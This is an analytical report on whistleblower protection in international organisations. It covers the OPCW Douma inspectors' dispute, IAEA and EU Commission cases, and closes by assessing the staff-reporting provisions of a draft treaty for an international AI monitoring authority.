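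The Investigation and Identification Team spent nearly two years on Douma and issued its report on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of the elite Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders on residential buildings. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, presented these findings to the Security Council, as UN News reported in *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

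The team had more evidence than the mission. It reviewed about 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples, and considered several explanations for what had happened. It also consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms "overall, consistent with exposure to chlorine gas in very high concentrations". This offers a possible answer to the German experts, because gas pouring through a hole into an enclosed stairwell or room could disable people much faster than a drifting cloud. Maté objects that this toxicologist considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos. If he is right, the OPCW has still not fully answered the German experts.

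Witnesses could speak more freely after Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. Later that month, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded in Douma told the news agency AFP that security officials had forced them to deny the attack. Abou Rahal (2024), in *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, reports that one doctor faced an investigator whose gun lay on the table, pointing towards him. Officials put recorders in the medics' pockets before the OPCW interviewed them in a Damascus hotel, then flew them to The Hague through Moscow. The medics expected to testify there in private, but the officials put them in front of a room of diplomats.

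These witnesses may feel pressure to please Syria's new rulers, who led the rebellion against Assad. But their account of being coerced is specific, and it greatly weakens the testimony that Syria and Russia had used to argue that nothing had happened.

Syria's new government has also arranged 32 visits by OPCW inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Most of this concerns the size of Assad's chemical programme. The OPCW has learned of more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that his government declared. These findings make Assad's denials less credible in general, but they do not prove what happened in Douma. The documents may eventually include orders or flight records from the day of the incident.

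The evidence strongly favors the OPCW's account. To stage the attack, rebels under bombardment would have had to obtain more than 40 bodies, including children's, and arrange them in a building. They would also have had to make the damage around two heavy cylinders look convincing and leave the right chemical traces, and no one has confessed to any of this since. The inspectors' supporters have never explained how the victims died, and Maté himself describes the deaths as unexplained. The German toxicologists gave a good reason to doubt part of the official account, but their opinion does not outweigh the other evidence.

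### The inquiry into the leaks

Arias, a Spanish diplomat, became Director-General in July 2018. A year later he opened an inquiry into how Henderson's assessment had reached the internet. His deputy oversaw it, and investigators from outside the OPCW interviewed 29 people. Their February 2020 report called Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B", although the press had already identified both.

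The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had given the assessment to the website, but they concluded that both had shared confidential information with people who had no need to know it.

The case against Henderson was fairly strong, whether or not he was right about the science. The head of the mission had told him in July 2018 not to contact outsiders about the cylinders. The next month he engaged university professors anyway and let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them. He told a senior official that he would give the professors only public material, but the USB drive he gave them contained documents and images classified as Highly Protected. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues.

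The case against Whelan was weaker. The investigators found that after leaving he had kept approaching staff about Highly Protected material, including some who had no need to know it. They also cited his letter to Arias as a sign that he wanted to keep influencing the investigation. The inquiry's findings omit his presentation in Brussels, which was a much more obvious breach.

Henderson declined to be interviewed, and Whelan set conditions for cooperating that the OPCW said its procedures did not allow. The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again.

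When Arias presented the results to member states, he said the two "are not whistleblowers". He described them as people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He added that they knew too little about the investigation and that their conclusions were wrong.

Arias was probably right that the inspectors' conclusions were wrong, but they could still have been whistleblowers, because rules like the UN Secretariat's protect people who report in good faith even if they turn out to be wrong.

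### Whether the inspectors had a fair way to be heard

While Whelan was still working on the report, his protest in June 2018 stopped a version he considered misleading, and he accepted the one that replaced it. According to Al-Bab (2019), Arias said the following year that the OPCW encourages serious professional debate among its staff. This episode partly supports his claim.

Whelan had much less success after the final report came out. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 about the missing toxicology and received no reply. In April he offered to fly to the Netherlands for a meeting. The Director-General's chief of cabinet said that protocol made this difficult and suggested another letter. Whelan thought the chief of cabinet, who had been France's representative to the OPCW when France took part in the missile strikes, had a conflict of interest. Arias answered in June but, by Whelan's account,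 addressed none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

That August Whelan emailed two officials who had been on the trip to Germany and asked them to help bring the matter to Arias. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who replied that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan says the OPCW notified him the same day that he was a suspect in the leak. He learned of the exchange years later, because the OPCW submitted it to the tribunal.

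Whelan is a party to the dispute and chose which letters to quote. The OPCW also fairly argued that he had missed the last seven months of the investigation, when the mission did most of its analysis. But he did not need the later evidence to ask why the report left out an opinion he had heard in person. Someone could have told him in one meeting whether the mission had considered the opinion and why it had disagreed.

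According to Maté, the OPCW later argued that Whelan had broken the rules by putting Highly Protected information in his letters to Arias. The organization may have had good reason to worry about how he stored or sent the information, since he no longer worked there. But Arias was entitled to know everything in those letters. If a former inspector cannot describe the evidence even to the Director-General, he cannot explain what he thinks is wrong with a report.

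The OPCW is outside the UN system, but the UN Secretariat's test for reports to outsiders is a useful comparison for Whelan's later disclosure. He waited about seven months after his first letter, and he could argue that the one reply he received did not tell him where the matter stood. He would have had more trouble showing that going public was necessary to prevent a significant threat or a violation of law. He also chose a sympathetic campaign group, when he could have tried to reach member states' delegations, whose governments were entitled to demand an explanation.

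After the inquiry, the OPCW made confidentiality training compulsory, required staff to confirm every year that they understood the rules, and began to review its code of conduct and secrecy procedures. These reforms made leaks less likely but gave inspectors no new way to object to a report.

### The tribunal's ruling for Whelan

Whelan challenged his punishment at the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from the OPCW, and won in late 2025. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal found that the OPCW had sanctioned him without properly informing him of the charges or giving him due process. It set aside decisions the OPCW had made against him in 2020 and 2022, and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000.

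The tribunal decided that the OPCW had punished Whelan unfairly. It did not rule on the attack or on whether the mission had suppressed evidence. The ruling attracted little notice until the end of April 2026, when Whelan's supporters presented it as proof of a cover-up in Douma. It matters for other inspectors because an organization that accuses someone of breaching secrecy may be tempted to keep the details of the accusation secret too.

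The remedy came roughly six years after the sanction and more than seven years after Whelan had left. As of May 2026, the inquiry report with its findings against "Inspector B" was still on the OPCW's website, although Al-Bab understood that the tribunal had called for the report to be withdrawn.

Whelan's victory resembles that of Francesco Zambon, who coordinated a WHO report on Italy's response to Covid-19. WHO withdrew the report soon after publishing it in 2020, and Zambon said a senior colleague had pressed him to change a passage about Italy's pandemic plan. The ILO's tribunal awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs because WHO had failed to distance itself from that colleague's allegedly defamatory statements about him. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticizes the tribunal for not treating WHO's conduct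 as retaliation. In both cases the tribunal compensated the author for how the organization had treated him but did not resolve the dispute about the report.

### How governments used the dispute

Russia took advantage of the inspectors' objections. On 26 April 2019, before Henderson's assessment became public, it sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders. Al-Bab suggests that Russia may already have had the assessment, though Russian engineers could have reached the same points independently. In January 2020 Russia arranged an informal meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video. Earlier, in April 2018, the Dutch authorities had caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car park.

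Western governments, which had bombed Syria over the attack, had an interest in preserving the official account. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, had helped design its inspection procedures and supported the inspectors. In October 2020 these governments and others blocked him from addressing the Security Council on the inspectors' behalf, but Russia's ambassador read out his statement anyway. Blocking him did not refute his argument, and it gave his supporters another example of suppression.

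In 2002 the United States pushed member states into dismissing Bustani before his term ended. The ILO's tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and threatened the independence of international officials, and it awarded him damages. The ruling is an encouraging precedent for Khan, if the tribunal decides that it can hear his case.

In March 2021, the Courage Foundation's *Leading International Voices and Chemical Weapons Experts Call for Accountability and Transparency* publicized a Statement of Concern in which Bustani and 24 others called for more openness. The inspectors' supporters had already asked the OPCW to let everyone who worked on the Douma investigation present their views to member states, but it did not organize such a session. A hearing before all 193 states would probably have become another contest between Russia and the West, but a closed session with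 a few independent scientists might have been useful.

This political pressure makes honest disagreement harder. An inspector with doubts has to consider that a government accused of an atrocity will quote them. Managers fending off hackers and propaganda may come to see a dissenting colleague as part of the attack. Syria's position at the OPCW has changed with its government. Member states suspended its voting and other rights in April 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, and the Executive Council adopted a decision to restore them in July 2026, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

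### Technical dissent and misconduct

The JIU's cases of dissent exposed a gap in the rules against retaliation, which do not cover professional disagreement. At an inspectorate, disagreement and misconduct can be hard to tell apart. An inspector who objects when her team leader prefers another expert's view of a cylinder's dents has only a disagreement, but if he deletes her measurements to hide the problem, she has misconduct to report.

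Whelan's complaint fell between these examples. He told Arias that his letter was about bias in the investigation, regardless of whether a chemical attack had taken place. Leaving out an expert opinion can be an ordinary editorial decision or a deliberate attempt to mislead, and an outsider would need to see the confidential file to tell which. An ethics office that looks only for misconduct would probably have declined to take up his complaint.

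The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, has a separate procedure for employees who disagree with a technical decision. An employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which a small panel of experts in the subject reviews. One panel member comes from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager must then decide and explain the decision in writing, and the employee can appeal.

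An inspectorate could adapt this by giving the panel clearance to read secret evidence. In the Douma case, a toxicologist and an engineer from outside the mission could have read both sides' work in 2019 and given Arias a short opinion. The OPCW could have published a summary without naming witnesses. This might have satisfied Whelan, and it would have shown other inspectors that the organization took objections seriously, though it would not have satisfied people who believed that Western governments controlled the OPCW. The panel would need the power to refuse repeated complaints, or a determined dissenter could delay every report.

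### Confidentiality and dissent at the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same conflict between secrecy and disclosure. Its safeguards inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's founding treaty forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Its agreements with states add duties to protect what inspectors see, and the obligation continues after they leave.

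The IAEA belongs to the UN system and has a whistleblower policy. An inspector there would probably report retaliation to the agency's ethics office, as in most UN bodies. That could work well for an inspector who had reported a colleague for taking a bribe from a plant operator. An inspector who believed that managers had softened a finding about a country's enrichment plant would be in a weaker position, much like Whelan's. The agency has no ombudsman, and a court case would go to the same ILO tribunal that heard Whelan's.

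The IAEA had its own dispute over an unpublished assessment in 2009. Safeguards staff had compiled a paper on Iran's past work on nuclear weapons and concluded that Iran knew enough to design a workable bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, did not publish it because he thought the agency had not verified the intelligence behind it. Parts of the paper leaked to the press, and France and Israel accused him of hiding evidence.

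The politics were the reverse of those in the Douma case, since Western governments wanted the staff's analysis published and the agency's head, ElBaradei, was sceptical. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published a detailed account of the same subject in 2011, and in 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. The staff were therefore largely right about Iran's past work, although it was reasonable for ElBaradei to want foreign intelligence checked before it was published. A procedure for technical dissent would have to serve staff who think their organization has been too cautious about accusing a state as well as those who think it has been too quick to do so.

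States can also put pressure on IAEA inspectors by refusing to accept particular individuals. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An inspector known for asking awkward questions can lose access to a country even if no manager in Vienna has retaliated, and no internal complaint would restore it. An AI monitoring authority would face a similar problem if companies or governments could veto the people who examine their systems.

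## The European Commission and staff who report outside their institution

Whelan took his evidence to a campaign group after the OPCW's Director-General stopped dealing with him. A European Union (EU) official whose superiors ignore a report can take it to the head of another institution, and EU law protects officials who follow certain steps. The rule grew out of the case of Paul van Buitenen, an auditor who passed internal documents to members of the European Parliament three months before the whole European Commission resigned.

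The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and manages most of the budget. In 1999 it had 20 commissioners, nominated by national governments. The directly elected Parliament can dismiss the commissioners only as a group, by a two-thirds majority. Parliament also decides each year whether to approve the Commission's handling of a past budget, a step called discharge. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reports on the accounts first.

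### Van Buitenen's letter to the Greens

Van Buitenen was an assistant auditor in the Commission's financial control department. *From Neglect to Protection* (Gijsenbergh, 2021), a history of how European institutions treated whistleblowers, reports that his superiors ignored his reports of irregularities in several programmes. In December 1998 he wrote to Magda Aelvoet, who led the Greens in Parliament. *EU fraud whistleblower is suspended* (Castle, 1999) reported that he handed over hundreds of pages about nine areas of spending. The Commission suspended him on 18 December, and an article listed by European Sources Online says he was on half pay.

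Much of the material concerned Leonardo da Vinci, a vocational training programme with a budget of about 620 million ecus, the euro's predecessor. The Commission lacked the staff to run it and hired a company, Agenor, to help. The Committee of Independent Experts' *First report on allegations regarding fraud, mismanagement and nepotism* (1999) lists what the Commission's own auditors found at Agenor. The company gave nearly all its printing to a firm with three employees and apparently no other client. Agenor split large bills into invoices of under 10,000 ecus, the level above which it needed three price estimates. Its head of administration had written herself cheques for 1.5 million Belgian francs.

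Senior officials already knew much of this. The financial control department had a draft audit ready in July 1998. In September the Commission's anti-fraud unit, UCLAF, counted 16 possible criminal offences and suggested writing to the Brussels prosecutor, but nobody did so that year. Sue Waddington, the member of Parliament (MEP) responsible for the successor programme, received an anonymous letter about the problems and asked the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, to confirm that the allegations were unfounded. Santer replied on 9 November, four days after Parliament had voted on the programme. He said that an audit had raised questions about "certain aspects" of its management. The experts called this reply misleading.

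In February 1999 the Commission sent four Leonardo cases to the prosecutor and ended Agenor's contract. The experts noted that action came quickly after van Buitenen's letter, but the audit was also nearly finished by then. The department sent it to the chair of Parliament's budgetary control committee on 10 December, around the time he wrote, so Parliament would have learned a good deal about Leonardo without him. His letter probably did more to hurry the Commission, which for almost five months had not referred the draft audit's most serious findings to the prosecutor.

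### What brought the Commission down

Parliament's dispute with the Commission began before the disclosure. The Court of Auditors had declined to vouch for the payments in the 1996 budget, and Parliament postponed discharge in March 1998, according to the European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 1)*. MEPs also doubted the independence of the Commission's anti-fraud work and objected that the Commission was withholding documents about its humanitarian aid office, according to a summary on Parltrack.

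In December, MEPs voted 270 to 225 against approving the accounts. Pauline Green, the Socialist leader, immediately tabled a motion to dismiss the Commission, according to The Irish Times' *Commission faces censure motion on budget of '96*. She wanted her group to vote against her own motion, so that its defeat would amount to a vote of confidence. Van Buitenen's documents do not seem to have caused this confrontation. Gijsenbergh writes that they drew little attention at first, and Aelvoet herself said that the uproar came from his suspension.

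MEPs learned of the suspension in early January, shortly before they debated the motion. Both the suspension and Santer's defiant speech made them angrier. In a show of hands after the speech, 15 Liberal MEPs supported dismissal, and by the day of the vote 30 did, according to European Voice (1999). The motion still failed, by 232 votes to 293. Parliament instead set up a committee of five outside experts. The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)* reports that Santer had proposed a joint committee and later called the proposal a strategic error because Parliament took control of the committee.

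The experts published their findings on 15 March 1999. They found no proof that any commissioner had profited from fraud, but they criticized Édith Cresson, a former French prime minister, for failing to act on Leonardo and for favouritism in one appointment. Most damagingly, they wrote that it was hard to find anyone in the whole hierarchy with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". Cresson would not resign, Santer believed he could not make her, and all 20 commissioners resigned within hours.

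Van Buitenen gave MEPs evidence, and the Commission made him a martyr by suspending him. But the dispute over the accounts would probably have led to a censure vote anyway, and the Court of Auditors had already criticized three of the programmes the experts examined. His disclosure mattered as much as it did because he made it to MEPs while they were deciding whether to dismiss the Commission.

The Commission reinstated him on full pay that April (Castle, 1999, *Whistle-blower's attack mars debate on Brussels reforms*) but did not give him back his old job. The next Commission, under Romano Prodi, reprimanded him for breaching confidentiality, and he moved through several posts where he could not work as a financial auditor. He resigned in 2002, saying he could see no change in Brussels, according to a BBC report reproduced by Against Child Trafficking as *Brussels whistleblower quits in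 despair* (2002).

### The anti-fraud office OLAF

UCLAF could not take up a case without notifying the commissioner concerned. In June 1999 the European Anti-Fraud Office, known by its French acronym OLAF, replaced UCLAF. According to a report carried by vLex, a draft resolution before Parliament's budgetary control committee in December 1998 had already called for a new office by the following June, so the reform was not simply a response to van Buitenen.

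OLAF investigates fraud against the EU budget and serious misconduct by staff and members of all EU institutions. Its head now serves a single seven-year term, can open cases without permission and may not take instructions from any government or institution. If the Commission threatens this independence, the head can sue it. But OLAF is still administratively part of the Commission, which appoints its head after consulting Parliament and the national governments. Like OIOS, it can recommend discipline or prosecution but cannot order either.

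A Supervisory Committee of five outside experts monitors OLAF's independence without interfering in current cases. The Committee of Independent Experts (1999) called this arrangement inadequate in its second report and proposed that a special chamber of an EU court supervise OLAF instead. The EU did not create such a chamber. Van Buitenen (2009) complained in *The European Anti-Fraud Office... Ten Years later* that the Commission had never properly followed the independent experts' proposals.

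The departure of the health commissioner John Dalli in 2012 showed the limits of the Supervisory Committee's power, since it could criticize OLAF's handling of the case but could not reopen it or discipline anyone. A tobacco company had told the Commission that a Maltese businessman was asking for money to influence Dalli, who denied any wrongdoing. Dalli left office after OLAF investigated. According to a leaked summary described in Nielsen's *Van Dalligate tot Olafgate*, the committee concluded that OLAF had not kept its independence from the Commission, which was also a source of information in the case. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory requested the full text in February 2013 and received it 17 months later, according to its *Supervisory Committee releases 29-page critical assessment of OLAF's Dalligate investigation* (2014).

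### Reporting in stages

The experts' second report also recommended that the Staff Regulations protect officials who report wrongdoing to authorities outside the Commission. A draft of the report condemned how the Commission had treated van Buitenen, according to European Sources Online's *Key proposals for cleaning up shamed institution* (1999). Neil Kinnock, the commissioner for administrative reform, introduced the first protection through a Commission decision in 2002, though he denied that van Buitenen was a real whistleblower.

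Articles 22a and 22b entered the Staff Regulations in 2004, and Article 22c followed in 2014. The Staff Regulations are binding law throughout the EU (European Union, 2025). The Commission therefore cannot weaken these articles on its own, whereas a Secretary-General could weaken the UN's bulletin.

Article 22a requires an official who learns at work of possible fraud, corruption or another serious breach to report it without delay to a superior, the head of the department, the institution's secretary-general or OLAF. The official can go straight to OLAF. According to *Whistleblower protection*, an article by the EU staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, EU judges have confirmed that staff who stay silent can be disciplined. Staff who report reasonably and honestly must not suffer for it.

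Article 22b adds a second step. The official can take the same information to the president of the Commission, the Court of Auditors, Parliament or the Council (where national ministers meet), or to the European Ombudsman. Two conditions apply:

- The official honestly and reasonably believes that the information is substantially true.
- The official has already reported it to OLAF or their own institution and allowed the time that body set for dealing with it. That body must tell the official within 60 days how long it needs.

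The official can skip the waiting period by showing that it is unreasonable in the circumstances. Article 22c requires every institution to have a confidential procedure for staff who complain about how it treated them after they made a report.

Suppose a Commission official finds that a consultancy is charging for experts who do not exist. She tells OLAF on 1 February, and in March OLAF replies that it needs until the end of September. If OLAF has done nothing by October, she can send her evidence to the president of the Court of Auditors. If OLAF had asked for three years, she could have gone to the president before the three years were up, but she would have risked a later ruling that three years was reasonable.

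Van Buitenen might not qualify for protection even now. He reported internally first, but then wrote to the leader of a party group rather than to Parliament's president. A president could pass such a letter to the right committee, but a small party outside the majority may have more reason to pursue it.

Guidelines from the European Medicines Agency, an EU agency, confirm that the rules also cover temporary and contract staff. The Dutch Socialist Party (SP) objects in *European Commission shouldn't be afraid of its own whistle-blowers* (2018) that people outside the institutions have no equivalent protection.

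### What an outside recipient can do

Most of the recipients under Article 22b have powers that the Commission cannot take away.

| Recipient | What it can do about the Commission |
|---|---|
| President of the European Parliament | Pass the matter to Parliament, which can question commissioners, refuse discharge or dismiss the Commission |
| President of the Court of Auditors | Have the court examine any EU spending and publish its findings |
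| President of the Council | Raise it with national ministers, who share control of the budget |
| European Ombudsman | Demand documents, question officials and publish recommendations, which are not binding |
| President of the Commission | Discipline staff or ask a commissioner to resign |

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, unlike the ombudsmen in UN bodies, who only help informally. A report to the Commission's president is external only when it comes from staff of another institution.

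An internal channel can fail because everyone in it answers to the same executive head. The Commission cannot order the Court of Auditors to stop an audit or decide whether the Ombudsman stays in office, even if it wants to bury a report. But an outside recipient may still do little. One person who said that the Court had not responded adequately to a disclosure to its president was able to complain to the Ombudsman, another independent body, which opened a case in June 2011. The European Ombudsman's *Article 22b of the Staff Regulations* (2012) records that the Ombudsman closed the case nine months later without finding further inquiries justified.

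Outside recipients can also expose the whistleblower. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about price-fixing by his employer. An official there inadvertently revealed who he was, and the Swiss police arrested him. His wife killed herself while he was in detention. In 1985 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to pay half of his damages, according to Gijsenbergh. The court held Adams responsible for the other half because he had not warned the Commission that his documents could identify him.

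In most respects, the EU's conditions for reporting outside the institution are easier to meet than the UN's. An EU official does not have to show that outside reporting is necessary to prevent harm, or that superiors would retaliate or destroy evidence. Once the waiting period has ended, the official can report outside even if the institution has sent a letter saying that the case is under review. However, the UN's rule covers reports to any outside person or body, whereas Article 22b names only five recipients. The EU also sets no maximum waiting period, so an institution could ask an official to wait a year, while a UN whistleblower would have to wait only six months.

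### How the rules have worked

Few staff seem to have used them. According to a summary of the Commission's answers to MEPs by the union Renouveau & Démocratie, OLAF had registered five cases of internal whistleblowing by Commission staff since 2015 and opened one investigation. Only three people had invoked whistleblower status in requests for assistance or formal complaints. The UN Secretariat, which has a workforce of broadly similar size, completed 49 first assessments of retaliation complaints in 2025 alone. The union is campaigning for stronger rules, and the figures may miss officials who told their superiors, but five cases in about a decade is still very few for an organization where reporting is compulsory.

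Several institutions were slow to adopt the procedures that Article 22c requires. In July 2014 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, asked nine EU institutions how they protected whistleblowers, according to EU Reporter. By early 2015 only the Commission and the Court of Auditors had adopted the necessary rules. In 2019 the Court of Auditors examined the ethics rules of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It found the rules largely adequate but saw room for improvement, and its staff survey gave mixed results on how well employees knew and trusted them.

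Marta Andreasen, whom the Commission hired as chief accountant in January 2002, lost her job despite Kinnock's early rules. She warned that the Commission's accounting system was open to fraud and refused to sign the 2001 accounts. The Commission removed her from the post within months. She took her concerns to MEPs and then to the press, and the Commission suspended her and, in 2004, dismissed her. An EU tribunal upheld the dismissal in 2007. Her superiors had other complaints, including that she had not told them about her suspension by a previous employer. But the Court of Auditors had also criticized the accounting system, and the Commission replaced it in 2005. The rules did not protect disclosures to journalists, and Article 22b still does not mention such disclosures.

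Staff also have difficulty proving that bad treatment resulted from a report. The General Court, which hears disputes between the EU and its staff, confirmed in a case brought by a parliamentary assistant that the duty to report covers such assistants. Jean-Monnet-Saar's *The European Parliament & Whistleblowers* criticizes the court for disregarding evidence that could have linked the assistant's harassment claims to the whistleblowing. Judges who consider harassment and whistleblowing separately may miss retaliation that takes the form of daily hostility instead of a single decision.

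### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The EU requires stronger whistleblower protection from its member states than it gives its own staff. A 2019 directive requires states to protect, under certain conditions, people who go public, and to presume that harm to a whistleblower is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The Commission took five states to court for adopting the necessary laws too late, and the EU's highest court ruled against them in March 2025. Articles 22a to 22c, which apply to EU staff, contain neither the protection for going public nor the presumption of retaliation. Renouveau & Démocratie wants the Commission to apply both to its own staff, set shorter deadlines and appoint an independent adviser for whistleblowers.

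According to the union Renouveau & Démocratie, Parliament criticized the protection of Commission staff in its discharge resolution of 29 April 2026. The Commission has since drafted new internal rules, which the union judges far too weak in *The draft revision of the whistleblowing internal rules falls drastically short* (2026). The rules matter beyond the Commission because the EU's diplomatic service plans to align its own procedures with them as far as possible. The new rules could shorten deadlines and improve support, but only a change in the law could add recipients to Article 22b.

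The Court of Auditors, one of the existing recipients of staff reports, has itself come under investigation. OLAF reported suspected fraud involving Klaus-Heiner Lehne, the court's president from 2016 to 2022, according to Courthouse News Service's *Court rejects EU auditors' bid to shield officials from interviews*. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which has prosecuted fraud against the EU budget since 2021, wanted to question the court's staff as witnesses. EU staff need their institution's permission to give evidence about their work, and the Court of Auditors refused it.

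The prosecutors sued, and the General Court ruled in their favor on 10 June 2026 in *European Public Prosecutor's Office v European Court of Auditors* (2026). The court did not decide whether Lehne had done anything wrong. But the ruling shows that EU prosecutors can go to court when an institution refuses to let its staff testify. French investigators had no such option in 2014, when the UN restricted what its human rights officer in Bangui could tell them.

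## Reporting abuse inside the authority proposed in a draft superintelligence treaty

EU officials can report abuse to bodies that the Commission does not control. No AI monitoring authority exists yet, but a published draft treaty makes it possible to check whether its staff could do the same. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

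The treaty would limit the computing power used in training, in which an AI system learns from data. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

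Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such a treaty, and they expect negotiators to rewrite much of it. The draft's gaps are therefore still easy to fix.

### Who would run the authority

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council governs the authority. Its initial members are the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) they may remain the only ones. The Council sets policy and the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. It decides by consensus, so either country can block a decision. Other countries can join the treaty, and the Council can invite some of them to its debates, but they cannot vote.

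The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work under the Director-General, who serves a four-year term and can serve a second. It has seven divisions: chip tracking, chip use, research controls, incoming information, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal and compliance.

Many of the inspectors would not work for the CTB. A training run that requires approval would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, and every member state would send a representative to the research controls division. These officials would presumably remain employed by their own governments, which affects how well the treaty would protect them.

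### What staff might see

Each of the CTB's powers creates an opportunity for abuse that colleagues could notice.

| Power | Abuse that staff might witness |
|---|---|
| See all the code and data for a monitored training run, and obtain copies of the model | A reviewer passes a company's methods to a competitor |
| Keep registers of chip clusters, with locations and quantities, updated at least every 90 days | An official leaves a cluster off the register or sells the list |
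| Pause a training run until the CTB considers it safe | A manager prolongs a pause to help a rival company |
| Change computing limits and research rules for 30 days in an emergency | The Director-General invents an emergency to stop one country's project |
| Exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe | A company pays for an exemption |
| Test new models and keep the detailed results secret | Managers bury evidence that a model has dangerous abilities |
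| Receive confidential tips from informants | An official tells a government which of its citizens has talked |

The registers of chip clusters are sensitive because they are also lists of possible targets. As a last resort, the treaty lets a member state use cyberattacks or military force against hardware if there is credible evidence that someone is using it to develop superintelligence. A false finding could help justify such an attack.

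Staff may also find it hard to tell abuse from normal practice. The CTB must give the United States and China all its information relevant to compliance. An analyst who sees a Korean company's trade secrets in a file being sent to the United States may be seeing a disclosure the treaty requires. She would have something to report if she learned that US officials had given the file to an American competitor. In the UN Secretariat, she could ask the Ethics Office whether a disclosure counted as abuse.

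An emergency change made by the Director-General expires after 30 days, but the draft does not prevent the Director-General from issuing it again. The United States or China could veto the change at once, while a country outside the Council would have to persuade one of them to do so.

### Whom the whistleblower article protects

Article X(2) defines whistleblowers broadly to include employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, as well as family members and close associates who help them or are at risk. This definition seems to include CTB employees.

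Whistleblowers must act in good faith and provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned breach of the treaty, or about anything else that seriously threatens humanity's survival. A report that the CTB had hidden a finding from one of the two powers would qualify, because the treaty forbids the CTB to withhold information from them. A report of sexual harassment or theft from the travel budget would not, although the UN's rules cover both. Scher and colleagues give secret training runs, undeclared chips and banned research as examples, all of which concern states and companies.

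Whistleblowers can report to the coalition, which means the member states and the bodies they set up, or to any single member state. They do not have to report internally first or wait for an answer, so a CTB employee could go straight to the government of Brazil if Brazil had joined. The treaty also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report, including a non-disclosure agreement. Under this rule, the secrecy agreements that the OPCW invoked against Whelan could not have stopped a protected report. The article does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or a campaign group.

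The ban on retaliation is much narrower. It requires the states party to the treaty to "prohibit and prevent" dismissal, harassment, prosecution, imprisonment and other reprisals. They must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. The CTB is not a party, so nothing directly forbids the Director-General from dismissing an employee for reporting. Arguably, the country where the CTB has its headquarters must prevent such a dismissal. But if the CTB had the usual immunity, that country's courts could not enforce the ban against the CTB.

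The treaty thus protects an American inspector against the US government better than it protects the CTB's own employees against the CTB.

When a state retaliates, the Council can order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, but it cannot compensate victims or give them their jobs back. Only a government can raise the complaint. The Council must then agree that a violation took place, so the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves. The draft also sets no deadline for dealing with complaints and does not reverse the burden of proof.

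### Missing offices and other checks

None of the fifteen articles or the appendices mentions immunity or provides for an internal oversight office, an ethics office, an ombudsman or a staff tribunal. Scher and colleagues left the annexes for later and mostly assigned them technical matters, such as the exact definition of an AI chip. The Director-General could create a division of investigators, but could also disband it. The legal and compliance division has no stated duties and could take on investigations, but it too would answer to the Director-General.

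Treaties often leave internal oversight to later rules. The UN Charter did not provide for anything like the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), and member states took 49 years to create it. The authority would hold far more dangerous information than the UN from its first day, so its members should not wait for a scandal before setting up internal oversight.

The draft has other checks, the best of which is that two rival governments watch the authority. Both must receive its information unfiltered, and each uses its intelligence services to run its own verification. If the Director-General hid a finding about Chinese chips from Washington, American satellites or informants might reveal it anyway. This protects the authority's findings without relying on the honesty of anyone inside it.

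The vetoes also help limit abuse. If a Director-General tried to stop a lawful American project, the United States could overrule the decision.

The Council can also recall the Director-General, but this seems to require consensus, like its other decisions. A member that has received a corrupt favour from the Director-General could therefore block the recall. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave the Council 15 members and allowed two-thirds of them to recall the Director-General, so no single government could have prevented it. Scher and colleagues instead concentrated power in the two leading countries because no agreement could work without them.

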